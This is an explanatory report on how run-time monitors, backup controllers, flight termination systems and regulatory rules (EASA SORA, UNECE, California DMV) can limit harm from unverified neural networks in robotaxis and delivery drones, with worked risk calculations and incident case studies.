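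A much simpler check ended the dragging. The woman's body held the car back, one front wheel spun, and the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car, though it never identified the cause. Without this response, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. Measuring the car's own motion therefore limited the harm where perception had failed, but only after several seconds.

Testing would probably not have exposed the flaw. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur for the same reason once every 10 to 100 million miles. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer of ordinary cars to complete at least 50,000 test miles before applying for a deployment permit. The chance of such an event in that distance is at most 0.5 percent.

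Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its units and changed it so that the car would remain stationary in the same situation. Koopman argues more generally that after a collision the car should wait briefly for remote staff, and that it should not move at all until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who may be under the car. He suspects that Cruise's designers chose an immediate pullover because stranded robotaxis had been criticized for blocking traffic. A much larger incident two years later showed that this criticism had some merit.

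### Hundreds of cars stopped by one power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

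*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) quotes figures that Waymo gave to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. The cars resolved 96 percent of these by driving on. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews, including those sent to the burning substation. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents with automated cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, though it acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power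 cut from its records.

No known perception error caused these stops. Waiting for advice is sensible when a car has low confidence about a junction, but planning for each car separately was a mistake. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Suppose each of the 829 cars needs help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average, about eight need help at any moment, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than 0.02 percent. Twenty remote assistants would then almost always be enough (Waymo declined to tell the city how many it has). But in a power cut, every car faces the same problem at the same time, so their needs are no longer independent and the calculation doesn't apply.

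When several cars stop on a road at once, they also make each other's stops worse. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. Drones over farmland don't have this problem. If a loss of satellite signals terminated the flights of 50 delivery drones at once, the expected number of deaths would be 50 × 0.00005, or 0.0025, which is 50 times the figure for one drone. On a city street, the hundredth stopped car can do far more harm than the first, because it may block the last way around the others.

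The power cut was not the only case. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis of the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, and that some passengers remained inside for up to 90 minutes. According to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026), Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July.

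One remedy is to take cars off the road before the shared cause reaches them. When heavy rain was forecast for 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet in advance and then paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Two cars still got stuck on or near flooded streets, but two are much easier to retrieve than 63. An operator can do this for a storm but not for an earthquake, which can't be forecast in the same way.

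### What the rules of 2026 require

Regulators now have to decide whether stopping a vehicle is enough to make it safe. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show with a safety case that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and must monitor it after approval.

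The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which does not imply that the risk is as low as possible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that, in this condition, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It may be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in a parking space. The requirements specify when the car must reach such a condition, but not which one or how.

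This flexibility is sensible because the best place to stop depends on the failure, but it also means that a car blocking an ambulance can satisfy the description. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE said in *ADS* (2026) that manufacturers need not report that a car reached the required state in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. Manufacturers also need not report conflicts on the way there, as long as the car reaches the state. A separate SAE proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that a car leaving its design domain must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

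The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the UN regulation, and California adopted its own rules in April 2026. The California rules require a safety case that covers operational safety as well as the technology, and companies applying to run driverless cars must report every immobilisation in the preceding year. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*, and local officials can set up electronic exclusion zones around emergencies. These rules address the consequences of a stop, which the UN definition largely leaves out. During the power cut, Waymo left a dispatcher on hold for most of an hour, which the new rules would prohibit.

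### Handing over control instead of stopping

When no stop is safe, the monitor needs a trusted backup that can keep the machine running. In run-time assurance, the monitor transfers control from the unverified function to this backup. Control engineers developed the idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still base their proposal on it in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, with a capable learned controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a switch.

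ASTM F3269-21, a standard from the American standards body ASTM International, applies the same structure to aircraft. Schirmer and colleagues explain that the standard calls the backup a recovery control function and requires enough evidence of its quality for it to count as "assured". Developers also have to check that the monitor and the recovery functions together cover all critical tasks. For example, a monitor for low height is of no use if the only recovery function is designed for getting out of bad weather.

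The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. Let S be the set of safe states. Let R be the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep the machine in S from then on. Finally, let F(x) be every state that the machine could reach from its present state x before the backup could take over after the next check, whatever the unverified function commands. The monitor may leave the unverified function in control only if

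F(x) ⊆ R.

If the flight starts in R and the monitor always follows this rule, the backup can always recover the machine, however badly the network behaves.

If the air taxi flies at 50 metres per second towards a row of towers and its backup turns away at a bank angle of 30 degrees, the radius of the turn is v²/(g tan 30°), or about 440 metres. If the monitor checks once a second and the handover takes another second, the taxi can fly 100 metres before the turn begins. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup when the taxi is closer than 540 metres. At 300 metres the taxi is still in S because it has not hit anything, but it has left R because the backup can no longer turn it away in time.

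Switching to the backup early interrupts flights that would have gone well. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes how designers handled this in Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter jets up before they hit the ground. It intervenes only after a human pilot would have reacted, so that it rarely disturbs a mission. The paper describes run-time assurance as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove properties of neural networks. But Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of fixed terrain.

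A car on a motorway has no such map of its hazards. If its backup is supposed to pull over, a state belongs to R only if the shoulder is free, so the backup has to detect a person standing there. If this requires a second neural network, developers must verify that network before they can call the backup assured, and verifying a network is the task they wanted to avoid. The monitor needs the same detection, because it cannot calculate R without knowing whether someone is on the shoulder. Zheng and colleagues warn that errors in perception carry over into any formal model built on it, so a correct proof about the switch would not help.

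A backup can sometimes use cruder perception than the main system. It does not need to distinguish a cyclist from a traffic cone if it avoids every object, and a laser scanner can detect most objects without a neural network. A false alarm only makes the car stop in a worse place, and only in an emergency. In the Cruise collision, however, the car's own body blocked much of its laser scanners' view of the woman, so a rule to avoid every detected object might still have allowed the car to move. A safer rule would treat any space the sensors can't cover as occupied. After a collision, the car would then stay where it was until a person had checked underneath.

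## What must still be verified

A backup that treats every hidden space as occupied works only if its software applies that rule correctly and its sensors show which spaces are hidden. Someone has to prove both, and an operation monitor needs the same kind of proof. The delivery drone's operator can leave the perception network unverified only by proving that the monitor's rules cover every serious harm, that the monitor evaluates them correctly, that the termination equipment works, and that no single fault can disable these safeguards along with the rest of the drone. The network must still meet a reliability requirement, although a much weaker one.

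### Checking that the rules are complete

Engineers validate a monitor by showing that its rules express what they meant to require, and verify it by showing that its code implements those rules. A monitor that correctly enforces the wrong boundary would pass verification but fail validation. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* draws this distinction because the two tasks need different evidence.

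Engineers can validate the rules without examining the network if they assume that an opponent chooses its output at every moment and tries to harm someone before a rule violation can stop the motors. Let d be the delay in seconds between a violation and the motors stopping. The rules are complete if, for every sequence of outputs that ends in harm, the drone breaks a rule at least d seconds before the last moment when stopping the motors would prevent the harm.

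The boundary rule passes this check for the town as long as d is shorter than the 5.5 seconds that the empty land beyond the line allows in still air. The argument depends only on the drone's speed, its height and a map. The check fails in the farmyard, because the opponent can return an empty list of boxes while a child lies in the grass.

This check still depends on people to list the harms. The opponent could also fly the drone into a helicopter inside the operational volume without breaking a boundary rule, and SORA has separate requirements for that risk. The map can be wrong too. If someone has built houses on the empty strip since the operator last checked it, the arithmetic will still be correct, but the distance it uses will be wrong.

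### Proving that the code follows the rules

Once the rules are right, a tool can generate the monitor's code from them. NASA does this with Copilot, a language that works on streams of measurements, as RTLola does. Copilot's compiler turns a short specification into a program in C, a language common in flight software. If the compiler makes a mistake, the drone carries a monitor that differs from the one the engineers reviewed.

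The CopilotVerifier tool checks each generated program against its specification. The main example in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18 degrees and turns it off above 21. A drone's monitor could smooth its height readings in the same way. The thermostat's specification treats the readings as an endless sequence. The C program stores only the last five, overwriting the oldest reading each time and keeping an index of its place in the list. The proof has to show that this difference in storage never changes the result.

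It does so with a bisimulation, a relation between the states of two systems. Whenever two states are related, each system can match any step of the other with a step that has the same visible effect, and the new states are related again. Here the visible effects are the alarms. If s(n) is the first reading in the specification's window at step n, and the C program stores k readings in an array called buf with the index idx, the two states are related when

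s(n + i) = buf[(idx + i) mod k] for every i from 0 to k − 1.

The tool then proves three claims:

1. Both programs start in related states.
2. From any two related states, the same new measurement takes both programs to related states.
3. Both programs trigger the same alarms in that step, with the same values.

By induction, the programs agree after any number of steps, so the proof covers a flight of any length. It also covers every possible reading, because the tool uses symbols instead of particular numbers and passes each claim to a solver, which searches for values that would make the claim false. For the thermostat, the tool had to prove 5 small claims about the start and 44 about a step, of which 30 ensure that the program stays within its array.

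This work found errors in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and wrongly generated code. In one case, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero in the C program, but the specification required 0. A monitor that applied this function to changes in height would have treated level flight as a climb. The developers fixed the errors. They had built the verifier in just under a year, with fewer than 2,000 lines of new code in the tool itself, because they could reuse existing solvers and models of C.

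The proof has limits, which an operator would have to cover in other ways:

- The tool trusts the compiler that turns C into machine code. It examines a version compiled without optimisation, while the drone may carry an optimised one.
- It treats arithmetic on decimal fractions as a black box. It proves that both programs perform the same operations in the same order, but not that rounding is harmless. Near 10 degrees east, a common 32-bit format can store longitudes only in steps of about 10 centimetres, which is small beside the drone's 7-metre allowance for errors.
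- It assumes that the function an alarm calls does not overwrite the monitor's memory. On the delivery drone this function would cut the motors, so it needs its own verification.
- It does not show that the verdict arrives in time. For monitors flown at NASA's Langley Research Center, the team added randomised tests and measurements of time and memory.

A proof of this kind also would not have exposed the flaw that makes the published fence for DLR's helicopter miss a crossing on an exactly east–west course. The specification contains the same faulty formula, so the tool would have confirmed that the code matches it. An aviation authority can still review a few formulas and a few dozen proved claims, which is far more than anyone can offer for the network. Official guidance exists on using formal proofs in aviation software, but the developers say they have more work to do to make this evidence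 convincing to auditors.

### Showing that the safeguards are independent

Correct code still gives a wrong verdict if the position data it receives is wrong. EASA therefore says in its 2022 guidance on termination systems that an automatic trigger should take its position from a different system than the one used for normal flight. If a person triggers termination from the ground, the termination system needs its own receiver on the drone, its own control unit and a separate frequency band.

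EASA accepts two satellite receivers and does not ask for a different technology, which it considers disproportionate for a system to which it gives only modest credit. However, jamming satellite signals disables both receivers. Suppose the monitor and termination equipment fail in 1 percent of crossings for ordinary reasons, and jamming causes another 1 percent of crossings and disables the monitor each time. The probability of failure, q, then doubles to 0.02, and the tolerable rate of crossings falls from 1 in 250 hours to 1 in 450.

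The drone and the termination system may share a power supply, since a complete loss of power can be expected to bring the drone down inside its operational volume. But a supply can also fail by delivering the wrong voltage or reversed polarity. EASA says such a fault should not both cause the drone to escape and disable its termination system.

Other common causes come from outside the drone. UK CAA's *Containment requirements*, the British version of these rules, lists hail, ice, lightning, bird strikes and strong radio fields, and warns that they can defeat a claim of independence without showing up in an analysis of the drone alone. Ice, for example, could block a speed sensor and jam a parachute hatch on the same flight. The British rules also allow a health monitor that responds when a critical function such as navigation fails. This would help against jamming, but it would also cause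 more needless terminations.

Flight tests cannot replace this analysis. To show by flight testing alone that a drone escapes beyond its buffer less than once in 100,000 hours, an operator would need about 300,000 hours without an escape. An operator who tests two failure rates separately and multiplies them needs far fewer hours, but must then justify multiplying them with wiring diagrams, evidence that the parts are separate, and a search for common causes of failure.

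### Testing the termination system

EASA sets out a design checklist and a series of tests for termination systems. Testers first activate the system at least ten times on the bench, then at least ten times after installing it on the drone. They then activate it 20 times in flight, at the lowest and highest operating heights and on courses at right angles to each other. They may record the signal instead of cutting the motors. If any test fails, they have to find the cause, fix it if necessary and start again from the bench tests.

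After forty successes in a row, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 7 percent per activation. EASA therefore adds an endurance test. Testers activate one installed system as many times as they expect it to be activated over its lifetime, including routine checks. For a drone that flies 300 days a year for two years, with one check a day, that means about 600 activations. If all of them succeed, the failure rate of that unit is probably below 0.5 percent per activation. Testing one unit provides little evidence about badly soldered joints in other units, or about corrosion.

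A system that passes everything earns credit for a failure rate below 1 in 100 flight hours. In the EASA's *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document*, the agency confirms that it designed the guidance to justify exactly this figure. For an operation at level II, EASA assumes a loss of control less than once in 100 hours, and an exit from the operational volume less than once in 1,000. The rate of escapes beyond the buffer is then below

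10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

With such a system, the delivery drone's losses of control would still cause up to 0.5 deaths per million hours on the farmland, but its escapes into the town would cause only 0.2. The total of 0.7 is below the target of one, whereas low containment without this credit gave 2.5.

The calculation multiplies one hourly rate by another, which understates the risk if a failure stays hidden until the next check. EASA requires at least one check before the first flight of the day at each site. Over eight flight hours without another check, a system that fails once in 100 hours would be broken 3.9 percent of the time on average, which raises the total to 1.3 deaths per million hours. EASA also says the pilot should be able to detect when the system is unavailable, which would reduce the problem if every important fault triggers a warning.

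The other weak point, which matters more for a learned component, is the assumption that a loss of control leads to a crash inside the volume at least ten times as often as to an exit. EASA considers this reasonable without an analysis of the design. The assumption fits a broken motor, but a drone whose network has chosen the wrong destination can still fly normally and leave the volume. If half of all losses of control took the delivery drone out of the volume, the total would be 1.5 deaths per million hours even with a system that fails in only 1 percent of cases. An operator who uses a network for navigation should therefore measure the rate of exits directly.

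The technical standard for flight termination equipment is nearly finished. CEN's *Means to terminate flight, requirements, and verification* (2026), which succeeds the draft discussed earlier, went to a formal vote in April 2026.

### Low, medium and high containment

Annex E of SORA 2.5 turns these concerns into requirements for the whole drone. The table follows the final European text of September 2025.

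| Requirement | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | No probable single failure may cause it, or it happens less than once in 1,000 hours | Same as low | No remote single failure may cause it, or it happens less than once in 10,000 hours |
| Response to leaving the volume | Immediate termination | Immediate termination | Immediate termination |
| Leaving the ground risk buffer | No requirement | No single failure may cause it | Same as medium |
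| Software whose errors could directly take the drone beyond the buffer | No requirement | Developed to a standard that the authority recognises | Same as medium |
| Evidence | The designer's appraisal and tests, and a declaration by the applicant | Supporting evidence such as tests, analysis or simulation | The same, and EASA verifies the design |

A failure is "probable" if engineers expect it at least once in the life of a part. It is "remote" if it will probably never happen to a given drone but may happen several times across all drones of that type. The "or" in the first row lets an operator meet the requirement by examining single failures, without calculating a rate. The British rules contain the same rates and choice, but the UK CAA assesses the operator's evidence even at the low level, where EASA normally accepts a declaration.

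Whether monitoring can replace verification of the network depends on the software row. EASA writes that a drone can meet both the single-failure rule and the software rule by keeping its termination system separate from the rest. For this purpose, it accepts a simple independent device in place of evidence about the flight software, whatever that software contains. Without this explanation, an authority could read the software row as requiring developers to apply a recognised standard to everything that steers the drone, and no such standard for neural networks was available when EASA wrote its guidance.

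The simple route covers only operations up to level II, and EASA recommends it for drones no more than three metres across. Under the 2025 rules, a designer's statement that a drone follows this guidance can count as evidence for medium containment. During the consultation, an industry association and other commenters asked EASA to accept drones that meet the single-failure rule without a separate device. EASA replied that this is possible, but the designer must prove it some other way because the method is too complex for a simple declaration.

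### How reliable the network still has to be

Even with perfect safeguards, the network must meet a reliability requirement. In the worked example, faults may send the delivery drone over the line at most once in 250 hours with a monitor, and at most once in 20,000 hours without one.

Developers can support such a rate with flight tests. If the true rate is r crossings per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−rT). By the rule of three, which is the 3/p calculation used for test landings, developers need 750 hours without a crossing to support a rate of 1 in 250 at 95 percent confidence, and 60,000 hours to support 1 in 20,000. If one crossing occurs during the tests, they need about 1,190 hours in total to support the rate of 1 in 250.

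A drone that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail the test, so developers have to aim much higher:

| True rate of crossings | Chance of 750 hours without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 250 hours | 5 percent |
| 1 in 500 hours | 22 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 47 percent |
| 1 in 2,500 hours | 74 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 93 percent |

The rule also assumes that test conditions match those of later use. Suppose a developer flies all 750 hours in summer and has no crossings. If snow makes crossings ten times as frequent and lies on the ground for a quarter of the year, the rate over the whole year could be as high as one crossing in 77 hours. More summer flights would not reveal the higher rate in snow.

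EASA attaches conditions to approvals based on flight tests. The tests must cover the full range of the intended operation, including its limits, and use the same procedures, crew training and maintenance as that operation. The designer must use enough aircraft and confirm that any later change to the configuration does not invalidate the results. Retraining a neural network is such a change, even if the code stays the same.

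Operators can also earn a higher level through experience. In EASA's example, an operator at level II flies over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the operator may move to level III and fly over areas with up to 5,000, provided the new areas introduce no new hazards or the operator deals with them. This condition is harder to meet with a camera and a network than with a satellite receiver. A receiver works much the same over a village as over a field, but the network's images of a village will include washing lines, trampolines and garden furniture, which may never have appeared in its images of the farms.

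Testers can test the safeguards without waiting for the network to fail, by feeding false outputs into the flight software or commanding the drone across a line over empty land. About 300 successful terminations in a row would support a q of 1 percent. EASA says authorities are still working out how to credit tests that deliberately induce failures, and for now they may decide case by case.

### Deriving the network's accuracy from the safety target

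For harms that no limit can prevent, developers have to work out from the safety target how accurate the network must be. Pai (2025) does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive images, and the system raises the alarm if the network finds it in at least six.

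Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing alarm counts as a minor failure. The safety analysis allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai first treats the images as independent. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, the alarm fails when at least seven of the 12 images are misses. The probability of this is

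Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 0.00005 and leaves a margin. A network that misses one sign in ten on single images therefore seems good enough for a system that may miss one in 5,000.

Pai also calculates how many test images the developer needs. To measure an error rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, a general bound requires

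n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, which is half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, the bound requires 26,393 independent images. Pai notes that the bound is pessimistic and that other methods may need fewer.

The calculation is more optimistic than the evidence supports, because successive images from a moving aircraft are not independent. If glare hides the sign in the first image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses either all 12 images or none, so a miss rate of 10 percent per image becomes 10 percent per sign, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges this dependence and argues that the independence assumption can be used to set requirements but not to verify them. Developers therefore also have to test the complete system on real sequences. By the rule of three, they need about 15,000 encounters with signs without a missed alarm.

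The same approach sets a requirement for the delivery drone's network on landings. Suppose the operator assigns half of the target to silent landings and half to everything involving the boundary. On the earlier figures, the drone may then miss at most 1 person in 200, and faults may send it over the boundary at most once in 500 hours.

| Requirement | Evidence at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
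| The drone crosses the line less than once in 500 hours | 1,500 flight hours without a crossing |
| The drone misses fewer than 1 person in 200 before landing | 600 landings with a person present and none missed |

Six hundred landings are not many, but they would take about 600,000 hours of ordinary service to accumulate. Developers would have to stage them, as DLR did with its mannequins, and show that the staged scenes resemble the yards where the drone will land. They can't know in advance how often children will lie under tarpaulins. The monitor greatly reduces the evidence needed for the boundary but does not shorten this second test programme.

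### Do regulators accept monitoring as a substitute?

SORA partly allows run-time monitoring to replace verification of the learned component. At levels I and II, operators normally do not have to show the authority how the drone's software achieves its reliability, and a separate termination system can satisfy the containment rules. A drone with an unverified perception network can therefore fly a suitable operation without anyone having approved the network.

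EASA is much more cautious at higher levels. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2024) explains how designers of medium-risk drones can show that their equipment is safe, but it excludes AI and warns that AI may need a separate demonstration. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2025) repeats the exclusion for levels V and VI and advises designers who plan to use machine learning to contact the agency early. It also requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. A trusted monitor could help a designer meet this requirement, but the document does not say that a monitor would remove the need for evidence about the network.

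The agency's separate guidance on machine learning does not treat monitoring as a replacement for verifying the learned component. Its central idea is learning assurance, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as the counterpart of the development process for conventional software. Developers have to define where and how the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test how well the network performs on new and disturbed inputs. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists performance monitoring alongside these tasks. Authorities should also ask how the operator will detect declining performance and changes in the data during use.

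This guidance is not yet binding. EASA published a first proposal for detailed rules in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each field of aviation, and wanted to leave room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that work on the individual fields was still under way in September 2026.

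The technical guidance has developed faster. EASA (2026) released the proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI in June and invited comments until 12 August. Earlier issues covered systems that assist people or work with them. The new one adds advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent during the operation. A delivery drone that chooses its own landing place would probably fall into this category.

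An industry standard is also late. A joint committee of the American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing guidelines for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish them in June 2026, according to its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still lists ED-324 among the standards in development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, gives June 2027 as the target for supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Pai's method has already informed the committee's work, so the standard may well have developers derive a network's required accuracy from a safety target.

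The United States is taking a similar approach. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes networks that are fixed before they enter service from systems that continue to learn. The FAA also plans to build on industry standards, and the committee presented its draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025. A finished ARP6983 would therefore matter in the United States as well as Europe.

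A principle in EASA's 2026 paper suggests how far run-time checks could replace verification of the network. It concerns software tools that aviation companies use in their work, not equipment on aircraft. EASA writes that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies all of its outputs, but that it does if people rely on the outputs without such a check. Applied to the delivery drone, this means that a person at the farm who confirms that the yard is empty, and stays to keep it empty, has checked the network's answer. A boundary monitor does not check that answer, so an operator who relies on the monitor alone is still relying on the network to find the child.
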